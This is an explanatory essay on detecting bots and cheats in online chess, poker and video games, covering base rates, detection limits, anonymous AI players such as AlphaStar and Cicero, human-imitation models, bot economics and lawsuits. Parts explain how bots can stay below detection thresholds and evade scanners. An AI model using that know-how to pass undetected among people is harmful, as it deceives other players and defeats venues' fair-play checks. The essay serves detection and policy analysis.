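Suppose 1% of a site's 1,000,000 accounts, or 10,000, are bots. The site's detector flags 95% of the bots (its sensitivity) and 1% of the humans (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 9,500 bots and 9,900 humans, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to humans. This happens even though the detector classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly, because humans outnumber bots 99 to 1.

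If the site could cut the false positive rate to 0.01% without losing sensitivity, it would flag only 99 humans, and about 99% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The general rule is:

odds that a flagged account is a bot = (bots / humans) × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The first fraction depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that are bots. If only 0.1% of accounts were bots, the original detector would flag 950 bots and 9,990 humans, and 91% of the accused would be innocent. The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating a 1% false positive rate as a 1% chance that the accused is innocent.

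A very low false positive rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector flags none of n players known to be honest, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). To support a claim of 0.01%, a site would need to test about 30,000 such players and flag none of them.

### Testing one player or a million

The international chess federation uses a version of this arithmetic in its rules. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), officials presume that a player cheated if the player's z-score is above 4.25 online or 5 over the board. The z-score measures how much better the player's moves are than their rating predicts. An honest player should exceed 4.25 by luck about once in 94,000 tests, and 5 about once in 3.5 million. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022) set the same thresholds.

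A score of 4.25 is powerful evidence against a player whom officials already suspected for another reason, such as a phone in the playing hall. The same score is much weaker evidence if officials found the player by testing everyone. A site that tests a million honest players once each should expect about 11 of them to exceed 4.25. If each plays 50 events a year and the site tests every event separately, it should expect about 530 such scores a year.

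FIDE allows for this by combining a player's score with the observed rate of cheating. Online, it calculates that a score of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. The rule doesn't state the rate it uses, but by the formula above, those odds would require about one cheat for every 93 honest players if every cheat exceeded the threshold. Many cheats will fall short because they take help on only a few moves, so the rate would have to be higher to justify the same odds. Over the board, a threshold of 5 gives 1,000 to 1 with one cheat per 3,500 honest players.

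The reason for suspecting a player also has to be separate from the games tested. Someone who loses to a string of brilliant moves and asks for a test of those moves has already selected them for being unusual. Regan warns chess officials about this kind of selection in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (2025). His screening test uses a fixed procedure and covers nearly the whole game, so nobody can pick out the suspicious stretch afterwards.

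### Guarding against mistakes

A venue can reduce false accusations by requiring two kinds of evidence to agree. If the site with a million accounts had two independent detectors, each with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, both would flag about 9,025 bots but only 99 humans. This works well only if the detectors tend to flag different honest people. A person who plays sixteen hours a day may fail both a test of session length and a test of repetitive routine. If half of the humans who failed one test also failed the other, the site would still accuse 4,950 humans. FIDE also lets chess officials use a z-score of 2.5 to support other evidence, although about one honest player in 160 would reach it by luck.

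Evidence from a device can also be wrong. In July 2010 Valve, which runs the Steam game store, mistakenly banned about 12,000 players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. Its anti-cheat system had compared a file on the player's disk with the copy in memory, and the two differed because Steam was updating the file. Valve reversed the bans and gave the players free copies of another game. In October 2023 Valve's anti-cheat system banned Counter-Strike 2 players who had switched on a new feature in AMD's graphics driver that altered the game's code to reduce delay. AMD withdrew the feature, and Valve later reversed those bans too.

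Mistakes like these are easy to notice because thousands of people complain about the same thing at once. A statistical detector's mistakes affect scattered individuals, and a support desk may struggle to tell their complaints from those of real cheats.

Human review can catch some false accusations if the reviewer looks at evidence the detector did not use. But at 20 minutes each, the 19,400 accounts flagged in the first example would take one person more than three years of full-time work. A venue can save its reviewers for accounts where a mistake would do the most harm and use milder measures elsewhere, such as delaying a withdrawal or requiring a camera at the next event.

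Penalties can also vary with the offence, and a mistaken ban does less damage if it is temporary. Gaijin, which publishes the combat game War Thunder, banned 3,200 accounts for bots or cheat software in the period before its November 2026 update, according to *War Thunder Bans 3,200 Accounts for Bots and Cheat Software* (Kicevski, 2026). It banned another 258 accounts for at least a week for deliberately killing teammates or spoiling others' games, but only 17 of them permanently.

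An appeal gives the accused another chance, but it may also leave them worse off. When the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko appealed against a cheating verdict, FIDE's Fair Play Commission also appealed. FIDE announced that the appeal chamber had confirmed his guilt and accepted the commission's case for changing the original decision. He received a three-year ban with one year suspended, and the active part ended on 18 October 2026.

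### Standards of proof

A private site is bound mostly by its own terms of service, which typically let it close an account on its own judgement. If it offers an appeal, its own staff usually decide it, often without showing the customer the evidence. In his update on Chess.com's closures, Rozovsky does not state how certain the site has to be before it closes an account or how many closures it has reversed.

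A sports federation has to prove its allegation to a panel, usually to the standard of "comfortable satisfaction". FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2* places this standard above a balance of probability and below proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the panel must also bear in mind how serious the allegation is. For chess, FIDE translates the standard into 99% to 99.9% confidence. If the estimated cheating rate behind them is right, these numbers seem stricter than the definition, because many people would call 99.9% proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

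However, a z-score above the threshold shifts the burden of proof to the player. FIDE's (2021) rules for supervised online events required such a player to prove on the balance of probabilities that they had played honestly. If the odds against the player really start at 1,000 to 1, they need evidence a thousand times more likely to come from an honest player than from a cheat. An improving junior with excellent results under supervision might have such evidence, but a player who simply got lucky has none.

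In a criminal court, the prosecution normally has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the accused does not have to prove innocence. Courts generally avoid giving that standard a number. Chess sites have some reason to differ, since they can't send anyone to prison. But a professional may lose their income if a site closes their account, so a low standard is harder to defend when the site's decision becomes public.

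### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at a tournament in St Louis. Carlsen then withdrew and implied that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating in "random games on Chess.com" when he was younger, as Morse reported for CNN, but said he had never cheated over the board.

The following month, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money. The site did not claim to have shown that he cheated over the board. FIDE's investigators later put the number of online games at no more than 55. The gap suggests that it is easier to establish that someone cheated than to identify the games in which they did.

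The investigators found no evidence that Niemann had cheated in St Louis or in his other over-the-board tournaments of the previous three years. But in FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, the disciplinary chamber found Carlsen's suspicion reasonable, given Niemann's confession and Chess.com's report. It fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason when he could have complained to the organisers in confidence.

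A player who has admitted cheating online is more likely than others to cheat, so there was more reason to investigate Niemann. But his past could not show whether he had cheated in a particular game. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others, and they settled in August 2023. Chess.com let him back onto the site but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game.

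### Kramnik's public statistics

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, began a longer campaign in 2023. He posted statistics about players in Chess.com's Titled Tuesday, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under that name. He relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings, according to the Fair Play Commission's complaint, which FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises.

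Long winning streaks look more suspicious than they are. Suppose a strong player wins 90% of games against weaker opponents. The chance of winning any particular 50 games in a row is about 1 in 190. But over 10,000 games the player will fail to win about 1,000 times, and a new streak can start after each failure, so about five streaks should reach 50 wins. Anyone who searches the records of many such players will find many more.

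The commission asked several experts to examine the claims. One of them, the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz (fast chess) players and found their streaks "entirely consistent with normal statistical variations". Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Hikaru Nakamura or Daniel Naroditsky, two American grandmasters whom Kramnik had singled out.

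Kramnik objected that the experts had misunderstood him. He said he looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks, and that his posts were requests for investigation, not accusations. He had not fully disclosed his method, so the disciplinary chamber declined to rule on whether it worked. The majority decided that an unvalidated method was not enough to publicly link named players with cheating, even if it might justify a private inquiry.

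The chamber's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed on this point. He argued that publishing statistics was not an accusation and that other leading players had voiced similar suspicions. He was right that the experts could not refute a method they had not seen. But if cheating is common in Titled Tuesday, that raises the suspicion against every participant without identifying the cheaters, and anyone who names a player as a cheater should have to supply evidence about that player.

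The accusations did serious harm. The Czech grandmaster David Navara, another subject of Kramnik's posts, told FIDE that he had suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 aged 29, said he was obsessed with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that the accusations caused his death, and Kramnik denies any link.

In July 2026 all three members of the chamber found Kramnik guilty of bullying. He said he had not intended it, but the chamber held that sports discipline, unlike criminal law, judges intent by how a reasonable person or the victim would see the conduct. FIDE banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. In a statement quoted by World Chess, Kramnik said he was being punished for "raising legitimate concerns". He appealed to the Court of Arbitration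 for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, and said he had also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 (РИА Новости, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026).

### What ban totals measure

Companies often publish the number of accounts they ban as evidence that they are dealing with cheating. The number depends on how many cheats there are as well as on how many the company catches, as this invented example shows:

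| | Active bots | Share caught | Bots banned | Bots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Detection improves | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Botting increases | 16,000 | 50% | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Bans rise by 60% in both of the later cases, but players face four times as many remaining bots in one as in the other. A company could also ban more accounts by lowering its threshold, which would lead it to accuse more innocent people.

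Ban totals also depend on what they cover. Valve reported banning 970,000 Counter-Strike 2 bot accounts, while TweakTown found 17,000 bans on an independent tracking site. The tracker covers only Valve's official competitive modes, not the casual modes and private servers where many bots collect items to sell. Neither figure measures how many people ran the bots, since one operator may own hundreds of accounts and open more after a ban.

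The shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds, which publishes weekly ban figures, banned 34,271 accounts between 12 and 18 October 2026, up from 27,162 the week before (Kicevski, 2026, *PUBG*). Only 20,929 of those bans were for cheating, and the rest were for offences such as killing teammates. The number of banned accounts was 62% higher than in a week in August, but the number of banned devices was 11% lower. Cheaters may have been using more accounts per device, in which case the rise in account bans would exaggerate any rise in the number of cheaters.

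Chess.com closed 136,000 accounts for cheating in December 2025, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many closures were mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean the site closed 136 honest players' accounts that month, and one in a hundred would mean 1,360.

A venue could estimate the base rate by choosing accounts at random and investigating them thoroughly. It could also run some bots of its own and see how many its detectors catch. Another method compares two independent detectors. Suppose one finds 600 bots, the other finds 500, and 300 appear on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's bots. If it also finds half of all bots, there are about 1,000 in total, and 200 are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if some bots are good at avoiding both detectors.

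## Imitation, cost and the limits of detection

A venue that judges players by their behaviour can detect bots only if they behave differently from people. The smaller the difference, the more play the venue has to record to tell them apart. There is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can perform with a given amount of play, and this limit matters more as programs get better at copying people. But a venue only has to catch bots quickly enough that running them loses money, even if it misses some.

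### The best any detector can do

Suppose honest players choose their actions according to a probability distribution P, and a bot chooses according to Q. The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that the detector flags the account. Its probability is the sensitivity if the account is a bot and the false positive rate if it is human, so for every possible detector:

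sensitivity − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on AI-generated images, derives the same limit from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics.

For example, suppose people bet 60% of the time in a certain poker situation and a bot bets 62.2% of the time. The distance is 0.022, so a detector that sees one such decision can flag bots at most 2.2 percentage points more often than it flags people.

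The distance grows as the detector sees more decisions. To work out how fast, mathematicians use another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

Here x runs over the possible actions. For the bot that bets 62.2% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.001. If decisions are independent, their divergences add up, so n decisions have a divergence of n × KL(Q, P). A theorem called Pinsker's inequality then gives:

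TV over n decisions ≤ √(n × KL(Q, P) / 2)

A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate needs at least 2 × 0.9² / 0.001 = 1,620 decisions if the KL divergence between agent and human behavior is 0.001 per decision. The 0.9 is the difference between the detector's two rates.

That number is a minimum, and real detectors may need far more. In the betting example, even the best detector needs about 5,300 decisions to reach a gap of 0.9, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. A detector with that false positive rate would be useless on a site where bots are rare. Cutting the rate to 0.01% while keeping the sensitivity at 95% takes about 14,000 decisions, or 187 hours of play at 75 hands an hour with one such decision per hand.

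*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between human and machine text limits a detector's AUC, and that in some cases a detector can reach this limit exactly. The limit falls towards 0.5, the score for guessing, as the machine's text becomes more like human text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the same mathematics to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If the two distributions differ at all, some event is more common under one of them, and a detector can count how often it happens, so the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of independent samples. Both results also apply to bots, so one that plays almost like a person may be impossible to identify after one evening but easy to identify after a year.

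### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats honest players as if they all behaved alike. In the earlier poker example, honest players' rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, so a bot that bets 62.2% of the time is well within the human range. A site that had a copy of the program could look for its exact rates, but to a site searching for unknown bots, it would look like a slightly aggressive player. If a bot's accounts varied as much as people do, this statistic would never distinguish them from people, however many hands they played.

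Decisions also depend on each other. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that a chess player's choices may depend on earlier plans as well as the current position. This dependence can make a bot much easier to find than the formula suggests. Suppose a person and a bot each choose between two equally likely actions, but the person repeats their previous choice 60% of the time, while the bot chooses afresh. Their decisions look identical when taken one at a time, so the KL divergence per decision seems to be zero. When a detector considers each decision along with the previous one, the divergence is about 0.02, and the minimum for a gap of 0.9 is only about 80 decisions.

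The average online poker player loses money because of the rake. A bot that copied the average player perfectly could not be detected from its decisions, but it would lose money too. To make money, it has to copy a winning player or play differently from humans.

A bot can collect more extra profit before it is caught if it departs only slightly from human play. If it halves its departure, its extra profit per decision roughly halves, but the KL divergence between its play and human play falls to about a quarter. The site then needs about four times as many decisions to detect it, so the bot can collect about twice as much extra profit in total. This takes about four times as long, which is one reason to run many accounts at once.

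### Three AI programs that played unannounced

Three research teams have entered strong AI programs in online games against people who did not know which opponent was the machine.

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an account called Master (at first Magister) played 60 fast games of Go on two servers, mostly against top professionals, and won them all. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* mentions reports that one game counted as a tie because the opponent's connection had failed. Master was a new version of AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind. DeepMind had quietly briefed Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, but had told the other opponents nothing.

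Many players suspected a machine, partly because Master played about ten games a day with hardly a break. Its results were even harder to explain, since a human who won 80% of games against such opponents would win 60 in a row only about once in 650,000 attempts. One professional offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat it. But players could not tell whose program it was, and some thought another team had built it. DeepMind's chief executive confirmed on 4 January that it was DeepMind's.

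**StarCraft II** is a war game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In 2019 DeepMind tested its program AlphaStar on the game's public European ladder, where players compete for ratings. Players had more warning this time. Blizzard announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would play anonymously and that the results would count towards players' ratings. Players could opt in to the chance of meeting it, and most did.

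AlphaStar had a separate agent for each of StarCraft II's three races. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe testing the agents at three stages of training. Each agent played 30 games at the first stage, 60 at the second and 30 at the third. The final agents won 61 of their 90 games and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind had limited the agents to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds to prevent them from winning through inhuman speed.

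Players still detected AlphaStar, although it was designed to play under human limits. The first clue was that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Players then watched replays and saw actions that would be extremely hard for a person. DeepMind responded by switching accounts regularly, among other measures.

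In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time, so Meta's program Cicero had to hold conversations as well as play. It entered 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

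The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but not that Cicero was in these games. Meta's researchers told them afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they expected people to hunt for the machine and treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it, but often failed.

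No message during the 40 games showed that anyone believed Cicero was an AI. In a chat after one game, a player suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the other players did not go on to identify it. Others may have wondered too, but the researchers could see only what players typed. Cicero's opponents also had little evidence to judge from. On average, each met it in about three games and received 64 messages from it, and usernames were hidden during play. Negotiations lasted only five minutes per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this time pressure helped people overlook its mistakes.

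People are not always good at spotting a machine, even when they know to look for one. *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021) asked people to judge whether a human or a computer controlled each character in clips from a fighting game. They were wrong more often than right. Three experienced players later judged ten characters each and got eight, six and two right. They also disagreed about what human play looked like.

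AlphaStar and Cicero both trained under a penalty for departing from human play, measured by KL divergence. Cicero's planning method gave each player a score of this form:

expected result − λ × KL(the player's strategy, typical human strategy)

A larger λ (lambda) gives more weight to playing like a person and less to winning. AlphaStar needed human examples to discover a wide range of strategies, and Cicero needed strategies that human allies would understand. The researchers added the penalty for these reasons, not to fool anyone. But it can also make a program harder to detect, because a detector needs more decisions when the KL divergence is small.

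### Models that copy human players

Other programs are built solely to imitate people. The best known is Maia, a family of chess models that learn from online games to predict what a person would play. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), the second version, Maia-2, takes a position and one of 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and predicts the move a player at that level would likely make, including mistakes. A similar model exists for Go.

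The newest version, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. Monroe and colleagues measured this on 884,049 positions from fast games on the chess site Lichess. They left out each game's first ten moves and any moves made when a player was short of time.

A bot can match people's moves less often and yet be harder to detect, so a success rate of 57.1% doesn't mean that a detector could spot the other 42.9% of moves. Suppose people choose one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A bot that always picked the first would match them 60% of the time, the best possible rate, but it would soon stand out, because a person would pick that move ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. A bot that varied its moves in the human proportions would match a given person only 52% of the time, but would be impossible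 to distinguish by those choices. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching scores for a related reason, that they miss the natural variability of human decisions.

Regan's chess test compares a player's moves with those expected at their rating, so it should not flag a human-like model playing at 1500 strength on an account rated 1500. The account would not gain rating points either, because it would win only about as often as before. Someone who sets the model to a higher level will gain points and may look like an improving player. *Matilda* (2026) extends this imitation to ratings above 2500, roughly grandmaster strength, by combining a model of human play with an engine's search.

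Monroe and colleagues report that researchers can identify individual players from a few games, so a chess site might notice when the play on an established account no longer matches its owner's style. Copying one person's style is harder than copying a skill level. *Matilda* cites work in which adapting Maia to one player required at least 5,000 of that player's games. A new account has no earlier games to compare, so this check would protect mainly against people who start cheating on an established account.

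### What general AI models can do

The programs above were built for one game, but a general AI model can play many games without special training. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested such models at two-player no-limit poker in March 2026. Each played 5,000 hands against a superhuman bot from GTO Wizard, the solver company that employs the researchers. These results are adjusted for luck:

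| Model | Big blinds lost per 100 hands | Seconds per hand | Cost per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136 | 9 | 8.1 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 10 | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 16 | 321 | 20.8 cents |

GPT-5.3 had the best result, but it needed more than five minutes per hand, far too slow for an online table. Claude Opus 4.5 was fast enough, and its result was too uncertain to conclude that it played worse. The models also varied their play too little. In one situation, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, a habit that would help an opponent beat it and might help a site detect it.

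Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut the losses sharply just by giving general models a detailed set of written poker rules. With these rules, GPT-5.5 lost about 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard's bot, compared with 19.4 for Slumbot, an older specialist bot. A player who loses so little to a near-perfect opponent would probably beat most casual players, but neither study tested that, and most online poker tables have more than two seats.

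*Game Arena* (2026) had general models play poker against each other. GPT-5.2 was the only one with an advantage over every opponent, winning 57% to 76% of its matches. These results don't show how the models would do against people. Developers have released newer models than those tested in all three studies, so the results probably understate what a bot operator could use in December 2026.

General agents can now play video games with the same controls as people. *NitroGen* (2026) learned to play by imitating 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, it improved on models trained from scratch by up to 52%. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another agent that uses a keyboard and mouse and learned from about 2,400 hours of recorded play and 1,000 hours of annotated play. Because such agents learn from people's inputs, they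 may avoid some of the timing patterns that expose scripted bots.

AI agents still have trouble with long tasks. In *GameWorld* (2026), an agent playing a game like Minecraft took sensible individual steps but failed to complete its goal. An operator who wants a character to kill the same monsters all night has little reason to use such an agent, because a simple script is cheaper and more reliable.

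### When a bot account pays

Even a bot that is hard to detect may not be worth running. Suppose an account earns r dollars a day after running costs, the venue catches it with probability h each day, and replacing it costs C dollars. The account lasts 1/h days on average, so it earns r/h before the venue bans it. Running it pays if:

r / h > C

If r is $20 and C is $100, an account must last five days on average to break even. The venue can make the bot unprofitable by catching at least one in five of its accounts each day, even though some will survive for weeks. These amounts are illustrative. The leaked bot-farm records described earlier work out at about $50 per session, and at $50 a day an account would break even in two days.

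The statistical limit and the cost model together give the amount a bot can earn before a site can safely identify it. If a site needs 14,000 decisions to identify a bot safely, and the bot makes 500 relevant decisions a day, it will earn for 28 days, or $560 at $20 a day. Even with a perfect detector, a site that relied on this evidence alone could make the bot unprofitable only if each replacement cost more than $560. A site can often do better by using other evidence, such as links between accounts.

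Running costs currently make general models a poor choice for small games. At 2.8 cents a hand, playing 1,000 hands a day with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $28, more than the $20 in the example. A specialist bot costs much less per hand, but someone has to develop it first. Operators can spread the development cost over hundreds of accounts, so a new detection method that forces them to redesign the bot may hurt them more than a few extra bans.

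**Identity checks** raise C. An operator who could once open an account with a new email address now has to find a real person with genuine documents for each one. An honest customer passes the check once, while an operator whose accounts last ten days has to pass it about 36 times a year for every account in use. Operators can still replace accounts by recruiting people, as the Siberian group did, but recruits cost money.

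**Confiscation** reduces what the operator keeps. Suppose the site holds all winnings for seven days and takes whatever it is holding when it bans an account. The operator then keeps an average of r(1 − h)⁷/h. With r still at $20, an account has to last this long on average to break even:

| | Replacement costs $100 | Replacement costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps all winnings | 5 days | 15 days |
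| Site takes the last seven days' winnings | 10 days | 21 days |

Either measure gives the site more time to gather evidence. Confiscation also provides money for refunds, but it makes a false accusation more costly, and honest players have to wait longer for their winnings.

### Bans issued in waves

Some companies wait and ban many detected accounts at once, in a wave. In May 2015, for example, Blizzard suspended more than 100,000 World of Warcraft accounts for six months for using bots. The delay hides how the company detected the bots. If a company bans each account immediately after detecting it, an operator can change one feature of the bot on a few accounts and see which ones survive. With monthly waves, the operator gets such a result only about once a month, and by then the accounts may differ in so many ways that the cause of the bans is unclear. A wave can also hurt a bot seller,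 because many of its customers lose their accounts on the same day.

Banning bots in waves lets them keep earning after they are detected. Suppose a detector finds each bot after three days, each bot earns $20 a day, and replacing a banned account costs $100. With immediate bans, an account earns $60, so the operator loses money. With a ban wave every 30 days, the account survives for another 15 days on average and earns $360, which makes botting profitable even with the same detector.

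Ban waves therefore make most sense where the company can undo the damage. A game publisher may be able to delete the gold that a bot collected before it was banned. At a poker site, the bot's opponents lose real money every day. The site could quietly block withdrawals from the accounts it has detected to keep the money available for refunds, but this may also alert the operator. It could also delay each ban by a random few days, which would make it harder for the operator to tell what triggered the ban without giving every bot up to a month of extra play.

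## Legal remedies against bot makers, users and venues

A banned bot operator loses an account and whatever money the venue can confiscate. A lawsuit or prosecution can cost far more, and it can also target those who have no account, such as the company that sold the bot. But winning a case is often easier than collecting the money. For example, US authorities have won about $42 million in penalties against ticket brokers who got round purchase limits, but agreed to accept about $4 million.

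### Players who run bots

A venue's terms of service are a contract, so a player who runs a bot where the terms forbid it is in breach. To win damages, the venue would have to prove who breached the contract and how much it lost. The loss from one player is tiny. Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, recorded that Blizzard spent $940,000 a year answering complaints about bots in World of Warcraft. Glider, the main bot, had sold 120,000 licences by September 2008. Even if Glider caused every complaint, the cost was about $8 a year per licence.

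A poker site can close a bot's account and use the balance for refunds without going to court, but the bot's operator may already have withdrawn most of the money.

In Britain, cheating at gambling is also a crime. Section 42 of the *Gambling Act 2005* applies to anyone who cheats or does anything to help another person cheat, so it could cover a bot's seller as well as its user. Cheating can include "actual or attempted deception or interference" in a game or the way the gambling is run. The prosecution does not have to show that the cheat won, or even had a better chance of winning, so losing money, as the bots that played Trebek did, would be no defence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

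Prosecutors would still have to prove that using the bot counted as cheating. In Ivey v Genting Casinos (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the professional gambler Phil Ivey had cheated by exploiting tiny flaws in the pattern on the backs of a casino's cards, even though he sincerely believed that this was fair play. A sincere belief that all online players should use software, which WinHoldEm's maker held, would probably not help a bot operator either.

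There is little sign that British prosecutors have tested this. The Gambling Commission's *Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005* lists one successful prosecution by the Commission up to March 2023, of a man who fixed greyhound races. The figure excludes cases the Commission passed to the police, because it does not track their results. Licensed gambling companies must report suspected cheating, but the Commission's *Section 42 Cheating* states that it has no general guidance on cheating or on devices that players own. The Commission decides each case on its facts.

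Poker bot operators elsewhere also seem to have avoided conviction. The bot rings at PokerStars, WPT Global and QQPK led to closed accounts and promises of refunds. In financial markets, by contrast, US prosecutors have won convictions against traders who used algorithms for spoofing, or placing orders they intended to cancel.

### Glider and the limits of copyright

Suing the maker of a bot could stop thousands of users at once. Michael Donnelly, a programmer and World of Warcraft player, wrote the bot Glider for himself in March 2005 and began selling it that summer through his company, MDY, for $15 to $25. In September, Blizzard used its scanner, Warden, to ban most of his customers. Donnelly changed Glider to avoid the scanner and offered extra protection for $5 a month. He wrote in an email that he wanted to make it "bad business" for Blizzard to keep changing its detection code. By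 September 2008, MDY had taken in $3.5 million.

A computer copies a game into its memory to run it. Players need Blizzard's permission to make that copy, and Blizzard's terms prohibited bots. Blizzard's main argument was therefore that anyone who played with Glider was copying the game without permission, and that MDY was helping them infringe its copyright. A trial court agreed.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in December 2010. It separated the terms of a software licence into conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises about other behaviour. Breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. A breach infringes copyright only if it also involves an act reserved for the copyright owner, such as copying or distributing the work. Glider neither copied nor altered the game's software, so Glider's users had broken a promise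 to Blizzard but had not infringed its copyright.

The court borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, while making one copy and reading the ending would only break the contract. Without this distinction, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in the licence. The distinction also affects damages, because US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss.

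Blizzard did better under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). One of its provisions prohibits selling technology that is designed or marketed to get round a measure controlling access to a copyrighted work. The court considered what Warden controlled:

| Part of World of Warcraft | Could a player reach it without passing Warden? | Did MDY break this provision? |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Yes, on the player's own disk | No |
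| Individual images and sounds | Yes, on the player's own disk | No |
| The live game world | No, only through Blizzard's servers | Yes |

Players had to pass Warden's checks to enter and stay in the live world, and MDY had advertised that Glider could avoid them. The law does not require an access control to be strong, so it did not matter that Glider usually avoided the checks.

Blizzard kept an injunction against MDY selling tools to evade Warden, but the appeals court threw out the $6.5 million judgment and ordered a trial on whether MDY wrongfully encouraged players to break their contracts. The case still stopped MDY from distributing Glider, because MDY failed to get the original sales ban delayed during the appeal.

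The decision gives venues a legal reason to scan for bots, even with a scanner that is easy to beat, because a seller whose bot evades it can be liable. The decision helps less against a bot that has no scanner to avoid. For example, a poker bot that watches the table from a second device may break the site's terms without bypassing any access control.

### Bossland

Other sellers replaced Glider. The German company Bossland sold Honorbuddy for World of Warcraft, along with bots and cheats for other Blizzard games. Blizzard sued Bossland in California in 2016, and Bossland did not defend itself on the merits. According to *Do Cheaters Ever Win?*, Bossland chose this approach to keep its revenue secret and make any judgment unenforceable in Germany.

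Because Bossland never had to disclose its sales to Blizzard's games, Blizzard estimated them. Bossland had counted 118,939 US downloads of its products since July 2013. Blizzard assumed that 36% of these were for its games and asked for $200 per download, the legal minimum:

0.36 × 118,939 ≈ 42,818 downloads

42,818 × $200 = $8,563,600

Blizzard pointed out that $200 was about the price of a one-year licence (GamesIndustry.biz, *Blizzard awarded $8.6m in Bossland lawsuit*). The court accepted the calculation and, according to TorrentFreak (2017), added $174,872 in lawyers' fees and banned Bossland from selling its cheats in the United States. Judge Carter's final judgment in *Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. v. Bossland GMBH et al* came to $8,740,235.41.

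Bossland's website stayed up afterwards, still carrying the slogan "botting is not against any law". PC Gamer's *Overwatch cheat maker ordered to pay $8.6 million in damages to Blizzard* found that British visitors instead saw a notice in which Bossland and its directors admitted that selling the software to UK residents infringed Blizzard's intellectual property and encouraged players to break their agreements. The company had made that admission in the English High Court in March 2017. The British case therefore changed what Bossland told British customers, although it involved no award on the scale of the American one.

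Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in January 2017 that Bossland's sale of bots for World of Warcraft was unfair competition because it deliberately obstructed Blizzard's business. Under competition law, Blizzard did not have to argue that players infringed copyright. Bossland was based in Germany, so a German court's order was also much harder for it to ignore than a foreign one.

### South Korea's criminal law

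In South Korea, making or distributing a game bot can be a crime. The Game Industry Promotion Act prohibits distributing programs that the game company has not provided or approved, or making them for distribution, if the purpose is to interfere with the game's normal operation. A prosecutor must therefore prove that purpose, but need not show that the bot evaded a scanner.

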